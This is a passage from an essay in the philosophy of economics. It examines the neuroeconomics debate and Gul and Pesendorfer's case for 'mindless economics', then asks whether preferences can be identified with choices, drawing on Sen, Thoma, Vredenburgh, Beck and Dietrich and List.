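Ruth and Vera make the same choice between any two lotteries, so an economist needs evidence other than their choices to tell which formula describes which of them. In the early 2000s some economists hoped to find it in the brain. *Neuroeconomics* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) starts from Jevons's doubt, expressed in 1871, that anyone would ever measure feelings directly. As long as economists could learn about feelings only from the behavior that feelings were meant to predict, it made sense to leave feelings out, and revealed preference theory did so by equating preferences with choices. But Camerer and colleagues thought that neuroscientists were beginning to measure thoughts and feelings directly, and that this reason for leaving feelings out no longer held.

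A modest version of their program adds variables to existing models. For example, research on addiction suggests that taking a drug reduces the pleasure people later get from other things, and that cues in their surroundings can trigger craving. An economist can add both effects to a utility function and keep the rest of the standard model. A more radical version starts from the question of how economics would have developed if economists had known about neuroscience from the start. Standard models describe people as if they had thought about each decision until more thought would change nothing. Camerer and colleagues objected that much of the brain works automatically, with little or no awareness, and that emotions strongly influence what people do.

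One of their examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people reject low offers, and brain scans showed that such offers activate the insula, a region that encodes pain and disgust at odors. Camerer and colleagues concluded that rejecting a low offer is partly an emotional reaction, even if the underlying instinct exists because a reputation for toughness is useful later.

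### Gul and Pesendorfer's case

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, objected to this use of neuroscience. Their essay began to circulate in November 2005 and came out in 2008 in a handbook that also contained several replies. They did not mind economists taking ideas from psychology, or responding to experiments in which people fail to behave as a model assumes. They did mind economists using facts about the brain to reject standard models. Dietrich and List find three claims in the essay:

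- Evidence: only people's choices should count in testing an economic theory.
- Content: an economic theory consists entirely of its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are equivalent.
- Maximization: an economic theory should represent people's choices, ideally as maximizing some function.

Much of Gul and Pesendorfer's case rests on the point that economists and psychologists use the same words for different things. Gul illustrated this in a talk prepared with Pesendorfer, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*. Camerer and colleagues had written that much risk-averse behavior comes from immediate fear, which seems to be largely traceable to the amygdala, a small brain structure. In a finance textbook, a person is risk averse if and only if her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is concave. Gul asked which statement is truer, and answered that it depends on the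 discipline. Ruth's utility for money is √x, which is concave, so she is risk averse in the textbook's sense even if a brain scan finds no trace of fear in her.

Gul and Pesendorfer's best-known example, which Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2006), concerns drug addicts. Suppose that addicts' purchases satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference, so that the addicts maximize some utility function. It would be absurd to infer that their brains have no separate functions and that the limbic system does not exist. Gul and Pesendorfer consider it equally absurd to refute an economic theory with evidence about the brain, because the theory makes no assumptions about the brain. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks utility theory describes the brain's anatomy, but it is less effective against a mentalist, who thinks the theory describes a person's wants and so could conflict with other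 evidence about them.

Gul and Pesendorfer also make an argument about testing, which Noah Smith quotes in his Noahpinion post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). If a new theory based on psychological evidence predicts choices that the old one does not, economists can test it against the choices people make. If it doesn't, the change is "vacuous". Either way, they argue, the psychological evidence plays no part in testing the theory.

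Gul and Pesendorfer's example of good practice is a 1979 paper by David Kreps on people who like to keep their options open. Suppose someone would buy an expensive car if she won the lottery and nothing if she lost. Before the draw, she would rather be free to decide later than commit herself to either course. Kreps treated this as a preference between menus, or sets of options, and found conditions on such preferences that hold exactly when a certain formula represents them. One condition is that she never prefers a menu to one that contains it. In their 2001 work on temptation, Gul and Pesendorfer used menus for the opposite case, a person who goes to a vegetarian restaurant so that she won't be tempted by a hamburger. In both cases a psychological idea inspired the model, but the model itself describes a pattern of choices that anyone could check.

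The talk also shows what the claim about content amounts to in practice. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin had proposed that people judge an option against a reference point, which is the option they end up choosing. Let U(y, x) be the utility of y to someone whose reference point is x. She can then choose x from a set if

U(x, x) ≥ U(y, x) for every y in the set,

which means that, once she has settled on x, she would gain nothing by switching. Kőszegi and Rabin also assumed that if y looks at least as good as x when x is the reference point, then y looks strictly better than x when y is.

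Let us say that x "holds against" y if U(x, x) ≥ U(y, x). If x does not hold against y, then U(y, x) > U(x, x), and by the extra assumption U(y, y) > U(x, y), so y holds against x. The relation is therefore complete. Gul and Pesendorfer show that choices fit the theory if and only if some complete relation, transitive or not, generates them, so as a theory of choice it is ordinary preference theory without transitivity.

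Kőszegi and Rabin would presumably find this irrelevant. They wanted to know why people dislike giving up a mug they own. They regarded the feeling of loss as a real experience, and thought people give it too much weight because they forget how quickly it passes. If so, someone who refuses to sell her mug may be making a mistake, and a description of her choices alone would not reveal it.

Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that their notion of welfare leaves no room for such mistakes. They define one option as better for a person than another if and only if she would choose it, given the opportunity. In standard economics, they write, "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". Evidence cannot disprove a definition, although economists could replace it with another. Gul and Pesendorfer use theirs to compare institutions while taking people's preferences as given. In their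 view, an economist who says that people would be happier with other preferences, or that somebody should intervene on their behalf, is engaged in "social activism".

Smith objects that every criterion of welfare involves a value judgment, including one based on choices. His example is that choices do not determine whether we should add up people's utilities or look only at the worst-off person. This example does not count against Gul and Pesendorfer, who use choices to assess each individual's welfare and do not defend any way of combining welfare across people. But his general point is right, because anyone who adopts a definition of welfare and then recommends institutions that do well by it is making a value judgment, even if the definition is simple and economists have used it for a long time.

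### Predicting choices from the brain

In *The case for mindful economics*, his reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, Camerer agreed that economists should predict choices and argued that brain data could help them do it. He thought some of their essay merely defined economics to exclude such data, and a definition can't be debated. But their essay also made the factual claim that Camerer and his colleagues had no example of anyone observing a parameter of choice, such as a person's degree of risk aversion, through brain imaging.

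Camerer offered a counterexample from a study he did with Ming Hsu and others on ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. The researchers estimated each subject's ambiguity aversion from choices involving money, and found that less averse subjects also had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They extrapolated this relationship to zero activity and predicted a value of 0.85 for the ambiguity aversion parameter. They then tested patients with damage to that region, whose choices gave an estimate of 0.82.

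The match is striking, but it is a single number for a small and unusual group. Gul and Pesendorfer could point out that the researchers needed choice data both to connect brain activity with the parameter and to check the prediction, so the study is no evidence that economists could do without such data. But it does count against the essay's statement that only choice behavior can reveal such a parameter, because the researchers predicted the patients' value before the patients made any choices.

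Camerer also argues that neuroscience can help narrow down competing theories. Economists have about a dozen theories of ambiguity aversion, all of which explain the basic experiments. Working out and testing what each implies for contracts, asset prices and so on takes a great deal of work, so Camerer suggests first discarding the theories that fit badly with what we know about the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this as a way to save time when deciding which theories to test against people's choices, but not as a reason to prefer one of two theories that make the same predictions about every possible choice.

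Economists can also describe many psychological findings in their own language. Diners who drink alcohol tip about two percentage points more, and an economist can say that alcohol and tipping are complements, like bread and butter. Camerer grants this, but thinks the translation becomes clumsy. When news outlets switched from "bovine spongiform encephalopathy" to "mad cow disease", people ate less beef. An economist could say that the new name gave them information, but Camerer doubts this. It seems more likely that the name caught their attention and frightened them.

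Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, takes a position between the two sides, and explains more clearly than either why many economists were unmoved. Let y be what someone chooses, x the conditions that economists usually study, such as prices, taxes and income, and ω everything else that affects her choice. Then

y = f(x, ω).

Neuroscientists want to look inside f. They ask how x and ω produce a pattern of brain activity z, and how z then leads to a choice:

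z = Z(x, ω) and y = Y(z, x, ω).

Economists traditionally treat ω as noise and ask how choices vary with x. Suppose a sales tax makes one shopper anxious about money and leads another to calmly recalculate her budget, and both buy ten fewer cans of beer a year. An economist who wants to forecast tax revenue can ignore the difference. It would matter if the two processes led to different responses to some other tax, but the economist could hope to learn that from sales figures.

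Camerer compared neuroeconomics to the theory of the firm. Economists used to treat a firm as a box that turns labor and capital into output, and they learned a lot by studying the contracts inside. Bernheim finds the analogy misleading because economists study trade, which happens between people inside a firm but not inside a mind. He adds that economists could have spent the last century studying the physics and engineering of production, but did not. He also points out that each box contains another, and asks whether good economics requires mastery of string theory.

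Still, Bernheim does not dismiss the field. The argument that ordinary data could settle any question that matters to economists assumes that they have such data, but often they don't, or the conditions it comes from are far from ideal. In Camerer's example, a company or regulator may want to know how many people would buy a product that has not yet been sold, and records of past purchases are of limited help if it is unlike anything on the market. Gul and Pesendorfer's argument about testing is weakest in such cases. Two theories may differ about choices that nobody will observe for years, and in the meantime other evidence can make one of them more credible.

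Smith's example from finance makes a related point using surveys instead of brain scans. Stock returns are slightly predictable over long periods. Some economists attribute this to changes in investors' aversion to risk, and others to irrational expectations. Price data alone cannot show which explanation is right, because an asset's price depends on both tastes and expectations. But economists can survey investors about their expectations, and if the answers help to predict prices, one could make money by using them to bet on prices. Gul and Pesendorfer might say that the bets and prices are still the final test of the theory, but an economist who had refused to look at surveys would not have known which prediction to test.

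### Standard economics and its hidden evidence

In *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, Burkhard Schipper (2009) sets neuroscience aside and asks whether even standard economics relies on choices alone. He imagines a black box that picks x when it could have had y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, whatever is in the box is better off with x. Then we learn that the box contains a machine. Most economists would not count a machine's welfare when evaluating a policy, so they must be relying on the information that their subjects are human. They cannot get this information from choices, because for any person's choices from a finite set of options, we can build a machine that makes the same ones, just as a lookup table can make the same holiday bookings as a program that computes utilities.

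A well-designed choice can distinguish a particular machine from a person. In Schipper's example, an economist named Bob is in love with Ann but wants to be sure that she is human. He offers her $100 to say yes if no odd number is the sum of two even numbers. An educated person will say yes at once, while a machine that searches through the numbers for a counterexample will never finish. But a machine that always says yes also passes, and for any further test Bob devises, some machine would pass it.

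Schipper also proves that, for any consistent list of axioms about choice, no procedure can decide for every machine whether its choices satisfy them. For any computer program, one can build a machine that first runs the program and, if it stops, then chooses as the axioms require. This machine satisfies the axioms exactly when the program stops, so a general test for the axioms would also determine which programs stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can do that.

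The theorem adds little to the case against Gul and Pesendorfer. As Schipper says, it applies equally to procedures that open the box and inspect the machine, so it does not favor one kind of evidence over another. The difficulty also disappears if the machine must answer within a fixed time, since we can then pose every choice problem on a finite list and wait for the answers. Schipper replies that choice theory does not determine what the time limit should be, but any real experiment has one.

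The simpler argument about the black box is harder to answer. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that deciding whom a theory is about comes before testing it, as a zoologist decides to study cats before collecting evidence about them. They could add that "better for the machine" is harmless because they use it to mean only "what the machine would choose". But then it is unclear why anyone should care about welfare in their sense. People care whether policies are good for human beings, and Gul and Pesendorfer's definition does not explain why a shopper's choices should count for more than a vending machine's.

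The philosopher Daniel Hausman also thinks Gul and Pesendorfer misdescribe what economists do. He has argued this since his reply to their essay in the same handbook, Hausman (2008), *Mindless or mindful economics*. In his view, economists don't define preferences by choices and couldn't do their work if they did, if only because people's choices also depend on their beliefs. He thinks economists work with much the same beliefs and desires that everyone uses to explain behavior, and that these are as familiar a part of the world as tables and chairs. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that they are recommending a practice that not every economist follows. But they could then no longer cite the success of standard economics as evidence for it, since the successful work might have relied on more than choices.

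### Four alleged mistakes

Dietrich and List object to four of the essay's assumptions. First, Gul and Pesendorfer treat the evidence for economics as fixed, although sciences regularly gain new kinds of evidence. The Higgs boson was purely theoretical until physicists had the instruments to detect it. Economists have not always confined themselves to choices either. In 1955 John Harsanyi listed people's choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction as two indicators of the utility they attach to a situation. *The methodologies of neuroeconomics*, a defense of research on individual nerve cells, similarly objects that the line between relevant and irrelevant facts about mental processing is arbitrary.

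Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that they are dividing the work between economists and psychologists, because economists are better at analyzing choices than at reading brain scans. This is reasonable advice about what economists should study, but it does not show that they should ignore psychologists' relevant findings.

The next charge is that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. A theory can be about more than the evidence for it, as in archaeology, so they need a separate argument for their claim about content. Their best argument is probably the practical one that disputes about a model's predictions sometimes end, while disputes about its meaning can go on forever. But the meaning can affect the predictions. Andrew Schotter, a co-editor of the handbook, argued in a passage Schipper quotes that we can trust a theory under changed conditions only if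 people choose for the reasons it gives. Stan's choices, for example, fitted Ruth's formula until somebody offered him a gamble with two prizes.

Dietrich and List also warn against concluding that something does not exist just because nobody can observe it. This is plainly a fallacy, but it is less clear that Gul and Pesendorfer commit it. Dietrich and List present it as one route to the claim about content, and they grant that radical behaviorists need not deny in daily life that people have minds. Gul and Pesendorfer can say that they exclude minds only from economic theory. Dietrich and List aim their positive argument at this more careful position. They argue that economists should accept whatever their best theories are committed to.

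Finally, they call the demand for maximization a dogma. Herbert Simon proposed that people often stop searching once they find an option that is good enough, and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that they rely on simple rules of thumb. These theories may be wrong, but economists have to find that out by research. Kant assumed that space must be Euclidean, and general relativity later showed otherwise. Gul and Pesendorfer could defend maximization as a useful discipline, since it forces a theorist to say exactly which choices her theory rules out. But a rule that doesn't involve maximization, such as "take the first apartment under $1,000 a month", also rules out many choices.

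### Mind and brain

Although Dietrich and List defend mentalism, they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to replace decision theory with neuroscience. They accept that brain processes produce everything people think and do, but reject the conclusion some enthusiasts draw from this, that the best explanation of a choice must be in terms of brain processes. In their example, a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. One could in principle trace the signals from its nose through its nerves to its muscles, but it is much easier to say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. This explanation is also easy to adapt. If the cat smells food in the living room instead, we expect it to go there, but nobody could make the same adjustment to a complete description of its neurons.

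A mentalist can therefore say that preferences are real without caring where they are in the brain. Similarly, if a computer crashes whenever someone installs a certain program, an engineer looks for a bug in the software before thinking about individual electrons. The software explanation and the electron explanation can both be true, but they describe different regularities, and the software explanation is usually more useful.

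Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer overlook this because they often treat "mental" and "neural" as the same thing. If so, Gul and Pesendorfer's arguments support at most a "brainless" economics, one that does not reduce to neuroscience, not a mindless one. The example of the addicts fits this diagnosis, since it is about the limbic system, which is part of the brain, and not about whether to ignore an addict who says that she wants to stop.

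Caplan draws the line in a similar place. Economists make assumptions about people's subjective probabilities and psychologists test them, so the two can contradict each other, while neuroscientists try to connect mental states with physical ones. Caplan was tempted to call for an economics that is "brainless, but not mindless", but decided that this went too far, because a brain scan might still help to answer a question such as whether people value money for its own sake. A follower of Savage could resist his argument about probabilities, since for her a subjective probability is only a number constructed from preferences between bets. On that view, a psychologist who asks people how confident they are is measuring something else, and mentalists and behaviorists would again disagree about whether the two ought to match.

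The distinction also complicates the neuroeconomists' proposal. Camerer and colleagues wrote of measuring thoughts and feelings directly, but the most popular kind of brain scan tracks blood flow. In 2005 a typical scanner could distinguish points about 3 millimeters apart and took several seconds, while researchers believed the relevant processes happened on a scale of 0.1 millimeters and a tenth of a second. Inferring disgust at a stingy offer from blood flow in the insula also requires a theory of what the insula does, and researchers build such theories partly by asking people what they feel. Scans, like choices, are therefore indirect evidence about the mind.

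### What economists still defend

Few economists now seem to follow the rule that only choices count as evidence, though many still trust choices most. Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, reports that choice analysts commonly treat data on actual choices as the "Gold Standard" and use surveys about hypothetical choices only as a last resort. Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, reviews a large recent literature on how people attend to, remember and combine information when they make economic decisions. Much of that literature traces apparently unrelated anomalies to a few strategies for simplifying hard problems, the kind of explanation Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to leave to psychologists.

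"The Case for Mindless Economics" held up better as a forecast than as an argument. In 2015, Smith found its logic unconvincing and thought that psychology had made real, if modest, contributions to economics, especially in finance, but he could hardly name a success for neuroscience. Measures of welfare based on psychology had also not replaced those based on choices.

Maximization remains more as a method than as a requirement. Even Camerer agrees that there will always be a role for working out which choices a formula allows, because this can reveal predictions its inventor had not noticed. Economists can do this for a theory about attention or regret as well as for a standard one, without committing themselves to the view that the theory is only about choices.

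Some still defend the claim about content on philosophical grounds. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) responds to the complaint that revealed preference theory does not give the causes of behavior, as a good theory should. It adopts a different account of explanation, on which a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few general patterns. A utility function that fits someone's choices of insurance, savings and holidays would explain those choices by showing what they have in common, even if it describes nothing in their head. This defense does not depend on Gul and Pesendorfer's restriction on evidence, since a survey or brain scan could help an economist find the pattern.

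## Whether preference can be identified with choice

A utility function may explain someone's choices by showing a pattern in them, but it does not follow that her preferences are that pattern. Beck reports that most philosophers of economics reject this identification, usually because of an argument about belief or one about causation. The economist Amartya Sen raised a further difficulty about how to describe the options.

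### Choice and belief

Sam eats a whole spoonful of green paste. He thinks it is avocado cream, but it is wasabi. An economist who looked only at his choice would conclude that he likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and would probably mispredict what he does next time. The example comes from Thoma, and it illustrates an argument that the philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman had made before her:

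1. If preferences were nothing but patterns in choice, then information about someone's choices would be enough to tell us her preferences.
2. The same choice can go with different preferences if the chooser has different beliefs.
3. So information about choices is not enough, and preferences are not patterns in choice.

Beck adds that many economic models contain one function for the agent's utilities and another for her probabilities, and predict a choice only from the two together. If the utility function already described her choices, the probability function would be unnecessary. The problem does not show up in consumer theory, where revealed preference theory began, because consumer theory usually assumes that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods.

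Beck points out that we can infer beliefs from behavior only if we already know the agent's preferences, so a behaviorist cannot define both by behavior alone. Savage's method does derive probabilities and utilities together from choices between bets, but it assumes that the person understands each bet the way the economist describes it. Sam's case violates this assumption, because he misunderstood what he was choosing.

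Another reply is that "preference" is a technical term, so economists may define it as they like. They could count beliefs among the circumstances of a choice and say that Sam prefers avocado to nothing if he would take avocado when he believes it is avocado. Guala objects that this brings back the psychological concepts that behaviorists wanted to eliminate.

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists need some psychology, but argues that they do not need much. On her view, which she calls a limited mentalism, they need information about beliefs only to describe the agent's options. Beck quotes her two conditions for this description. It should be consistent with the agent's beliefs about her actions and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. It should also include any feature the agent perceives that affects her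 choices, meaning that in some situations she would choose differently depending on whether she believed the feature was present.

Suppose Sam eats the paste on Monday, learns what it was, and refuses an identical spoonful on Tuesday. If the option is "a spoonful of green paste", he has reversed his choice. If it is "avocado" on Monday and "wasabi" on Tuesday, he hasn't, and we can say so without explaining why he likes one and not the other. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, emphasizes that her concession covers what agents believe or perceive, but not what they want. She thinks the best reason for revealed preference theory is its generality, not a general hostility to minds. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long deliberation, and researchers have applied decision theory to rats and pigeons too. A behavioral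 notion of preference lets economists study them all with one theory, without settling how each of them decides.

Beck's answer concerns the second condition. Sam knows that the paste is green and that it came in a white dish, and he believes that it is avocado. The description should include his belief about avocado but not the color of the dish, because only that belief affects what he does. According to Beck, the straightforward explanation for this is that Sam's preferences, or the factors that motivate him, track whether something is avocado. If so, Thoma's condition selects the same features as an existing proposal by Roberto Fumagalli, which is based on what the agent's preferences track. The two proposals would then differ only in wording, and Thoma would be using information about motivation after all.

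This seems too quick. An economist can change the dish, then change the label, and watch what Sam does, without having any view about his motives. This can show that a feature makes a difference to Sam's choice without showing why, so Thoma can keep motives out of the definition of preference. But Beck is right that her proposal gives us no reason to be behaviorists, since a mentalist can use the same information and also explain it. The concession is also awkward for anyone who says that only choices count as evidence, because the easiest way to find out what Sam thought he was eating is to ask him.

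### The polite guest

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen called the idea that choices can be internally consistent "essentially confused". He argued that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's goals, values or norms. His best-known example is a dinner guest who is too polite to take the last apple. Dietrich and List discuss a similar person who always takes the second-largest piece of cake.

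Suppose a guest follows that rule with apples. He takes the medium apple when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small apple when offered only a small and a medium one. The first choice reveals a preference for medium over small and the second reveals the opposite, so he violates the weak axiom. Suppose also that a penny would not be enough to change his choice, so he isn't indifferent between the two. Then no ranking of the three apples fits what he does.

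Yet he is behaving sensibly, and we can find a ranking that fits his choices if we describe each apple by its size and by whether it is the largest on offer. The ranking puts a medium apple that is not the largest first, a small apple that is not the largest second, and any apple that is the largest last. He therefore takes the medium apple when there are three, but the small one when there are two, because the medium apple is then the largest.

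The objection to behaviorism is then as follows:

1. According to behaviorism, a preference is a pattern in someone's choices between options.
2. Whether her choices form such a pattern depends on how we describe the options.
3. Her choices do not determine how we should describe them.
4. So her choices alone do not determine her preferences.

If options can be described in whatever way makes the choices consistent, the axioms rule nothing out, because some such description always exists. One can label every option with the occasion on which it was available, and assign a utility of 1 to everything the agent took and 0 to everything she left. No labeled option occurs twice, so no choice can conflict with another. The shopper who bought coffee over tea, tea over cocoa and cocoa over coffee then satisfies the strong axiom, and so does anyone who picks at random.

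If we label the guest's apples by the menu they came from, his preferences no longer predict anything either. We get five options, three from the first menu and two from the second. There are 120 ways to rank five options without ties, and 20 of them fit his two choices. We can't use any of the 20 to predict what he will do when offered a medium and a large apple, because those would be two new options. If we instead describe him as avoiding the "largest on offer", we can predict that he will take the medium one.

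So there has to be some limit on redescription. Thoma's second condition usually excludes the date of a choice, because the date usually makes no difference to what is chosen. But read literally, it allows facts about what else is on the menu, which often do make a difference. The circular shopper takes tea when the alternative is cocoa and leaves it when the alternative is coffee, so the condition would allow "tea when the alternative is cocoa" as a separate option, and her choices would no longer count as circular. If we exclude facts about the menu to prevent this, we also exclude "largest on offer", and the guest's choices count as inconsistent again.

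*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's rule that the description must include "everything that matters to the agent". Mentalists can use this rule to limit what counts as a relevant difference between options. The guest cares whether he looks greedy, but the shopper may be unable to name anything about cocoa that makes tea better when cocoa is also on offer. A strict behaviorist has to read "matters" as "makes a difference to her choices", which leads back to the previous problem.

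Behaviorists can instead treat the description of the options as part of the hypothesis. An economist can decide in advance to distinguish only whether an apple is the largest, then test the same distinction on cake and armchairs. She can also check whether the guest takes the large apple when nobody is watching. A description that uses few features can correctly predict many choices, which the occasion labels cannot do. Sen's claim is still correct, because this limit on descriptions comes from the economist's interest in prediction and not from the choices themselves. But the limit does not require her to say anything about the guest's motives.

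Redescription can also rescue expected utility from Allais's example, one of the cases that Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine. Many people take a certain million over a lottery with a 1 percent chance of nothing, but prefer a 10 percent chance of 5 million to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. Let nothing have a utility of 0, 1 million a utility of 1 and 5 million a utility of 1.2. Now suppose that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a different and worse outcome, with a utility of −2. The first preference requires that

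0.11 × 1 > 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.10,

which is true. The second requires that 0.10 × 1.2 be greater than 0.11 × 1, which is also true. The −2 may describe a real dread of regret, or it may just be a number that makes the formula work. The two choices fit both interpretations, and to tell which is right we would need either more choices or some other evidence about how the person feels.

### Causes of choice

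"Sam ate the paste because he preferred eating it to leaving it" sounds like an explanation. If the preference is the choice, it means only that he ate the paste because he ate it. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, gives a version of this objection that applies to dispositions as well:

1. Revealed preferences are dispositions to behave in certain ways.
2. Such dispositions cannot causally explain choices.
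3. So revealed preferences cannot causally explain choices.

This is a problem for behaviorists because economists often cite preferences as causes, and because a theory that explains is better, other things being equal, than one that doesn't. Some behaviorists accept the conclusion. The economist Ken Binmore says that if Pandora chooses b over a, we describe her as preferring b and assign it a higher utility. He calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to say that she chooses b because it has a higher utility. He thinks the purpose of the theory is to forecast what people do.

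Vredenburgh wants to preserve a role for explanation, and she has offered two ways to do so. The first, in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019), appeals to unification. *Metaphysically Explanatory Unification* explains that the unifying patterns are patterns of argument, and a good theory needs only a few of them to derive many facts. The traveler's utilities do well by this standard, since one measurement is enough to derive all her choices between lotteries over the three cities.

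The explanation may still seem circular, because "She chose tea, so she chose tea" is also a pattern of argument, and patterns like it can derive every fact. Unificationists therefore add that a good pattern must be stringent, meaning that it restricts what we can put into it. Expected utility meets this requirement if we hold the descriptions of the options fixed, but not if we label every option with its occasion, because we then have to put in a separate fact about utility for every choice we derive. So the defense works only if we limit redescription.

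Mentalists also have little to disagree with here, since they can accept that the traveler's utilities unify her choices and add that something in her produces the pattern. And we cannot work out how to change the pattern just by knowing that a utility function unifies it. The same utility function unifies the bookings of both holiday programs, but an engineer would have to alter each program in a different way.

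In a later paper, Vredenburgh makes the more ambitious claim that dispositions can be causes. Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation. In her version, dogs and cats live on a grid, and each has a tolerance threshold. A dog with a threshold of 40 percent stays where it is if at least 40 percent of its neighbors are dogs, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell that meets its threshold. If the groups are about the same size and every animal has the same threshold, the population stays randomly mixed when that threshold is below one third and becomes segregated when it is above.

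The threshold is a disposition, since it specifies what a dog would do in different neighborhoods. If the thresholds had been lower, the neighborhoods would not have become segregated. Counterfactual theories of causation say roughly that effects depend on their causes in this way, so on such a theory the dispositions help cause the segregation. They may also explain it better than the animals' psychology does. Some dogs may dislike cats, while others may enjoy a mixed neighborhood as long as 40 percent of it is dogs, and the neighborhoods become segregated either way. Vredenburgh argues that an explanation is better if it leaves out differences that don't matter.

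Schelling's model is highly simplified, but it refutes the claim that dispositions can never explain anything. A disposition even explains a little about an individual move. If a dog with a threshold of 40 percent moves when three of its eight neighbors are dogs, we learn that it would have stayed if there had been four. However, Vredenburgh grants that psychological explanations of a single person's choice are often better. If we know someone's reasons, we may be able to predict what she would do with a new kind of option, which we cannot do from a rule that covers only the old ones.

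Beck's criticism concerns a related defense, based on the interventionist theory of causation. According to that theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention changes X alone and cuts it off from its usual causes. One choice can clearly cause another in this sense. For example, if an intervention kept a cook from turning on the gas, the cook wouldn't strike a match. But behaviorists also have to make sense of connections like the one stated by the independence axiom, which implies that someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers "coffee if the coin lands heads" to "tea if the coin lands heads". Some economists and philosophers think the first preference determines the second. If preferences are choices, the first choice would then have to cause the second.

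Suppose we intervene by pushing her hand so that it lands on the tea. Whatever made her go for coffee is still there, so we should expect her to pick the coffee lottery as before. The first choice therefore did not cause the second, and more plausibly something inside her causes both. A behaviorist could avoid this result by denying that anything inside the chooser affects the second choice, but that is absurd. The behaviorist could also say that a proper intervention on the first choice changes its inner cause too. Beck then asks how this view differs from functionalism, on which a preference is whatever state plays the right causal role.

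This argument works well against the claim that individual choices cause each other, but less well against Vredenburgh's claim about dispositions, because pushing someone's hand does not change what she is disposed to do. Admittedly, it is hard to say what would change a disposition and nothing else. Vredenburgh considers a school program that encourages positive associations with another group, but notes that it might lower some people's thresholds and raise others'. She answers that an intervention only has to be logically possible. We can say, for example, that the moon's position affects the tides even though nobody can move the moon.

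Behaviorists can also treat the context as the cause of a choice. "She prefers x" would then mean that she chooses x in a certain context, and we could change her choice by changing the context. Beck does not object to the idea that contexts affect choices, but he thinks it gives a poor account of what economists say about preferences. He borrows an example from Guala in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a neighborhood Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to take place but expects nobody else to contribute, while Vince hates Christmas fairs and would never contribute. To describe this difference as one of context, we have to include Tony's expectations in the context, which reintroduces psychology. Tony also regrets that there will be no fair. If preferences are inner states, it is clear why his regret is evidence that he would give if others did. A behaviorist can use the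 same evidence, but it is less clear what justifies her in doing so.

### Actual choices and dispositions

How strong the objections are depends on whether "choice" means what people have done or what they would do. If it means what they have done, the objections succeed. Sam's one spoonful does not show what he prefers, and a preference could not cause a choice if the two were the same event. Identifying preference with past choice would also leave out most of what economists call preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, and prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. These rankings are supposed to explain what the players do, but neither player can choose mutual cooperation, because the other must cooperate too.

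Dispositions do better here, because we can ask what a player would pick if an experimenter offered her the outcomes directly. But someone might happily take the best payoff from an experimenter and refuse to get it by betraying a partner. We would then have to decide whether the two are the same outcome, which is the problem raised by the polite guest. Sen's argument therefore applies to dispositions too. It shows that behaviorists need a way of describing options that choices alone do not provide, though they can select one for how well it predicts choices.

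The argument from belief shows that a disposition to choose is a disposition to respond to options as the agent sees them. This refutes a behaviorism that excludes all mental states, but not Thoma's version, which excludes only motives. As for causation, dispositions can explain patterns in what many people do. Vredenburgh's concession about single choices limits the usefulness of dispositions but does not prove that they explain nothing.

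Beck still thinks mentalists can offer something more, which Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit called a program explanation. Such an explanation cites a general property that many different mechanisms could realize, and so narrows down what could have caused the behavior. According to Beck, behaviorists cannot explain choices this way because they refuse to say anything about the mechanisms behind them. This is not obviously true of dispositions. If the guest is disposed to leave the largest apple on every menu, then whatever mechanism is at work in his head must detect which apple is largest and steer his hand away from it. A behaviorist who accepts this has already said something about the mechanism, and a functionalist would say that she has described a preference.

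## Preferences as inner states

The objections from belief and causation count against identifying preferences with choices, but they don't tell us what preferences are. Someone could accept both and still doubt that the ranking in an economic model describes anything in a person's mind. Dietrich and List argue that it does, and they hope to convince even economists who care only about choices. Their argument has three premises:

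1. The best economic theories of decision-making are committed to relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally accept as real whatever the best theories are committed to, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Unless we have independent reasons to doubt the best economic theories, we should provisionally accept that the preference relations and utility functions in them correspond to something real.

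### Testing the argument

A theory's commitments are the things that must exist if it is true. To find them, Dietrich and List consider every way the world could be if the theory were true, leave out any that its users would dismiss as far-fetched, and identify what the rest have in common. Nearly every economic theory of individual choice is committed to the existence of a preference relation.

This shows less than it seems to, because a list of cities with their populations also contains the relation "at least as populous as", and nobody thinks of that relation as something beyond the populations. Dietrich and List grant a similar point about preferences. If someone's choices under certainty are perfectly consistent, exactly one ranking fits them, and the status of her preferences might then be seen as a mainly metaphysical question.

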